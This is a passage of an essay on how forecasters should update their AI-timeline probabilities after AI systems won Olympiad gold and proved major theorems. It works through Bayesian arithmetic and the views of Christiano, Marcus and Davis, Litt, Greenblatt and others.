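People who put the chance of gold on long timelines at 40% and those who put it at 70% disagree about how separate mathematics is from other work. The long-timeline world can be divided into two cases. In the first, mathematics is separate, so AI gets very good at it, perhaps because proofs and answers are easy to check, while general research ability stays decades away. Gold then has an 80% chance, the same as on short timelines. In the second, the skills are linked, so AI that is far from general research ability is also far from mastering mathematics. Suppose gold then has only a 20% chance. Someone who gives the first case a one-third chance gets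 an overall figure of 40% (1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 20%), while someone who gives it a five-sixths chance gets 70%.

The table extends this simple model to repeated successes, assuming that each new mathematical success has the same chances as the first and that the successes are independent within each case.

| Chance that mathematics is separate, if timelines are long | Short timelines after one success | After three | Limit after any number |
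|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% | 74% | 75% |
| 5/6 | 53% | 54% | 55% |

Most of the change in each person's estimate comes from the first success. Further successes make it very hard to believe that AI is far from mastery in both mathematics and other research, but they don't help distinguish short timelines from a world in which only mathematics has advanced. If the first person treated three successes as unrelated evidence and doubled the odds each time, they would reach 89%, which is much too high under these assumptions. Either person would need evidence from other kinds of work to go past the limit.

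Real successes aren't equally likely. A Millennium problem is much harder than an Olympiad paper, and someone may think that solving one requires skills that also matter outside mathematics. If so, a solution would be less likely in a world where mathematical ability is separate from general research ability than in a world with short timelines. The limit on how much further successes can favor short timelines would then no longer apply. Counting the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proofs as strong additional evidence requires an argument of this kind.

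### Christiano's numbers

Christiano provides a real example of such a calculation. He wrote in 2022 that a win for Yudkowsky might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he considered gold about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't, the same ratio as 80% to 40%.

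His actual probabilities were far lower. His 8% for gold and his planned revision together imply a 12.8% chance of gold if transformative AI comes by 2040, and 6.4% if it doesn't. Only the ratio of these two probabilities affects the size of the revision, so a result can be strong evidence even for someone who thought it improbable either way. If there had been no gold by 2025, he should have gone from 25% to about 23.7%, a small drop because he already expected that outcome.

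He also planned to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He thought an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on effort and engineering quality than on slow, smooth growth in model size.

But he said his revision would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction" if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own rule the 2025 medal should raise his estimate to somewhere below 40%. He also doubted that the bet would reveal much about the deeper nature of intelligence, because theorem proving had received little investment and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate from.

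### What people concluded in 2025

Before the contest, Greg Burnham wrote in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that if AlphaProof solved two to four problems and language models solved one or two, the results would be consistent with no progress at all. Afterwards, again writing for Epoch AI, he saw little evidence of new capability beyond greater reliability. He thought the lopsided exam made gold likely on almost any view of the systems' limits, a reason that does not depend on whether mathematics is separate.

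Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the performance "awfully impressive" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025). They were cautious for a different reason, which was that neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier models. They therefore saw little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would work on other problems. They also took the clumsy style of OpenAI's proofs as a sign that its system was not simply a standard language model, so they doubted that it could do the same range of tasks.

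Marcus and Davis called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. They pointed out that an AI system had autonomously proved a theorem of even middling importance only once, in 1996. They also argued that the skills tested at the Olympiad are far from the most important ones in research, since many medallists became competent but not outstanding mathematicians.

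The mathematician Daniel Litt gave a similar warning in July 2025. He found the gold medal immensely impressive but thought it obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not "clearly on the horizon". High-quality research takes months or years, while Olympiad contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem. He suspected that AI would run into the same obstacles in mathematics as in many other jobs, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He allowed that AI might overcome some or all of these soon. If he is right that the obstacles are shared, an AI that overcame them in mathematics would also have made progress on other work.

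Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lengthened his timelines a month after the medals. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calls it "substantially less likely" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, will arrive before 2029. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that more reinforcement learning would make progress very fast in 2025, especially on programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Such progress might have produced a model by August that could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Instead, he thought progress on such tasks had been only somewhat faster than before.

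The title mentions GPT-5, but Greenblatt explained in a comment that most of his revision came from 2025 as a whole and that the release only prompted him to write it up. He lengthened his timelines despite a remarkable result in mathematics because he judged them mainly by progress in software engineering, which had been disappointing. He considered software engineering closer to the work that would speed up AI development.

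Another comparison of forecasts with outcomes somewhat supports treating the two fields differently. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly early-career AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040. Their median predictions for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. So mathematics surprised most forecasters while AI research tasks went roughly as expected, which is what we would see if the two fields were partly separate. However, the comparison is unfair in one respect, because these forecasters were predicting a single year while the tournament's participants had to look three years ahead.

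### How those views fared in 2026

The sceptics' predictions about mathematics did badly. When Marcus and Davis dismissed Schmidt's forecast, they pointed to the lack of important theorems proved by AI. That argument no longer holds, because ten months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. One can still argue that a world-class mathematician also chooses important questions, which the AI systems did not do.

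Litt's example held up no better, since Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof 16 months later. But Litt had said only that the medal did not put such a proof clearly on the horizon, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, and Alpöge guided the model towards a suitable version of the problem. Litt also changed his assessment when better evidence arrived, as his excitement about the unit distance result showed.

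The people building the systems had also underestimated progress. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) reproduces Alexander Wei's account of predicting in 2021, as a doctoral student, that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025. He thought everyone else was too optimistic. After leading the work that won gold, he still considered the Millennium problems very far away. It is therefore hard to believe anyone who now says the 2026 results were obvious because mathematics is easy to check, unless they said so beforehand.

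Marcus and Davis's other claim has held up better. They said there was no good reason yet to assume that the techniques would work in other fields, and the evidence from those fields, including the agents' attempts at AI research, is still mixed.

The two sides still disagreed after the autumn results. Alexandr Wang of Meta thinks skill in mathematics is linked to skill in other fields, so he expects AI to automate research in those fields too. Yann LeCun responded by pointing to the limits of driverless cars. He treats mathematics as separate and looks for evidence in the physical world. Neither man gave a date for general research ability in his reported remarks, so nobody can calculate how much the proofs changed either man's timeline.

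In *How OpenAI Beat Math*, Palazzolo compared mathematicians' likely anxiety after OpenAI's October release of 722 papers with what software engineers had felt for months. The comparison is apt, but programming is the other large field with easy automatic checks. Someone who considers mathematics a special case for that reason would have expected AI to affect programmers early too, so this kind of evidence also does little to distinguish the two views.

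### Did anyone change the standard afterwards?

People often accuse sceptics of finding a new test each time AI passes an old one, but the accusation is fair only if the sceptics had accepted the old test. In July 2025, Marcus and Davis published a list of open questions, including whether the systems could handle scientific problems, what they cost to run, and whether better mathematics made them worse at other things. They can consistently keep asking those questions after the Navier–Stokes proof, but not claim that AI was always going to succeed at research mathematics first, since they had called a forecast of it fantasy. Similarly, LeCun's driving test changes the standard only if he had agreed that hard mathematics would settle the matter.

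A clearer case of selective evidence came in the summer of 2025. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* criticises Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, for writing that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". GPT-5 had disappointed many people when it came out that August. A commenter quoted in the article replied that OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model instead of the one that had won gold. Anyone who counts a disappointing product as evidence against short timelines should also count the unreleased model's medal as at least weak evidence for them.

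Before the event, Christiano put the chance of a bronze or silver medal at roughly 20%. He said that either would not change his views, and he specified roughly how much a gold would. This makes his planned update more credible than an interpretation offered only after the medals.

Other arguments for short timelines are less well supported. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* correctly predicted the medal in a bet against Michael Vassar. It also predicted that little of fundamental importance would be left once AI could beat humans at mathematics. Winning the bet did not test that second prediction, which assumes that mathematical ability is not separate from other abilities. Scott Aaronson similarly appeals to what sceptics would once have said about Millennium problems, but cites no probabilities that they recorded at the time.

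Writing probabilities down in advance would make such arguments easier to settle. Suppose that in July 2025 someone had put the chance of a Millennium Prize proof by the end of 2026 at 10% if timelines are short and 2% if they are long. If they had thought short and long timelines equally likely, the proof should raise their probability of short timelines to 83%. Had they said 8% instead of 2%, it should rise only to 56%. A written record would prevent a sceptic of short timelines from unfairly changing 2% to 8% after seeing the proof, or an enthusiast from changing 8% to 2%.

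A good record on such questions doesn't yet show whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes this century. The participants also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%, close to each group's estimate for Olympiad gold.
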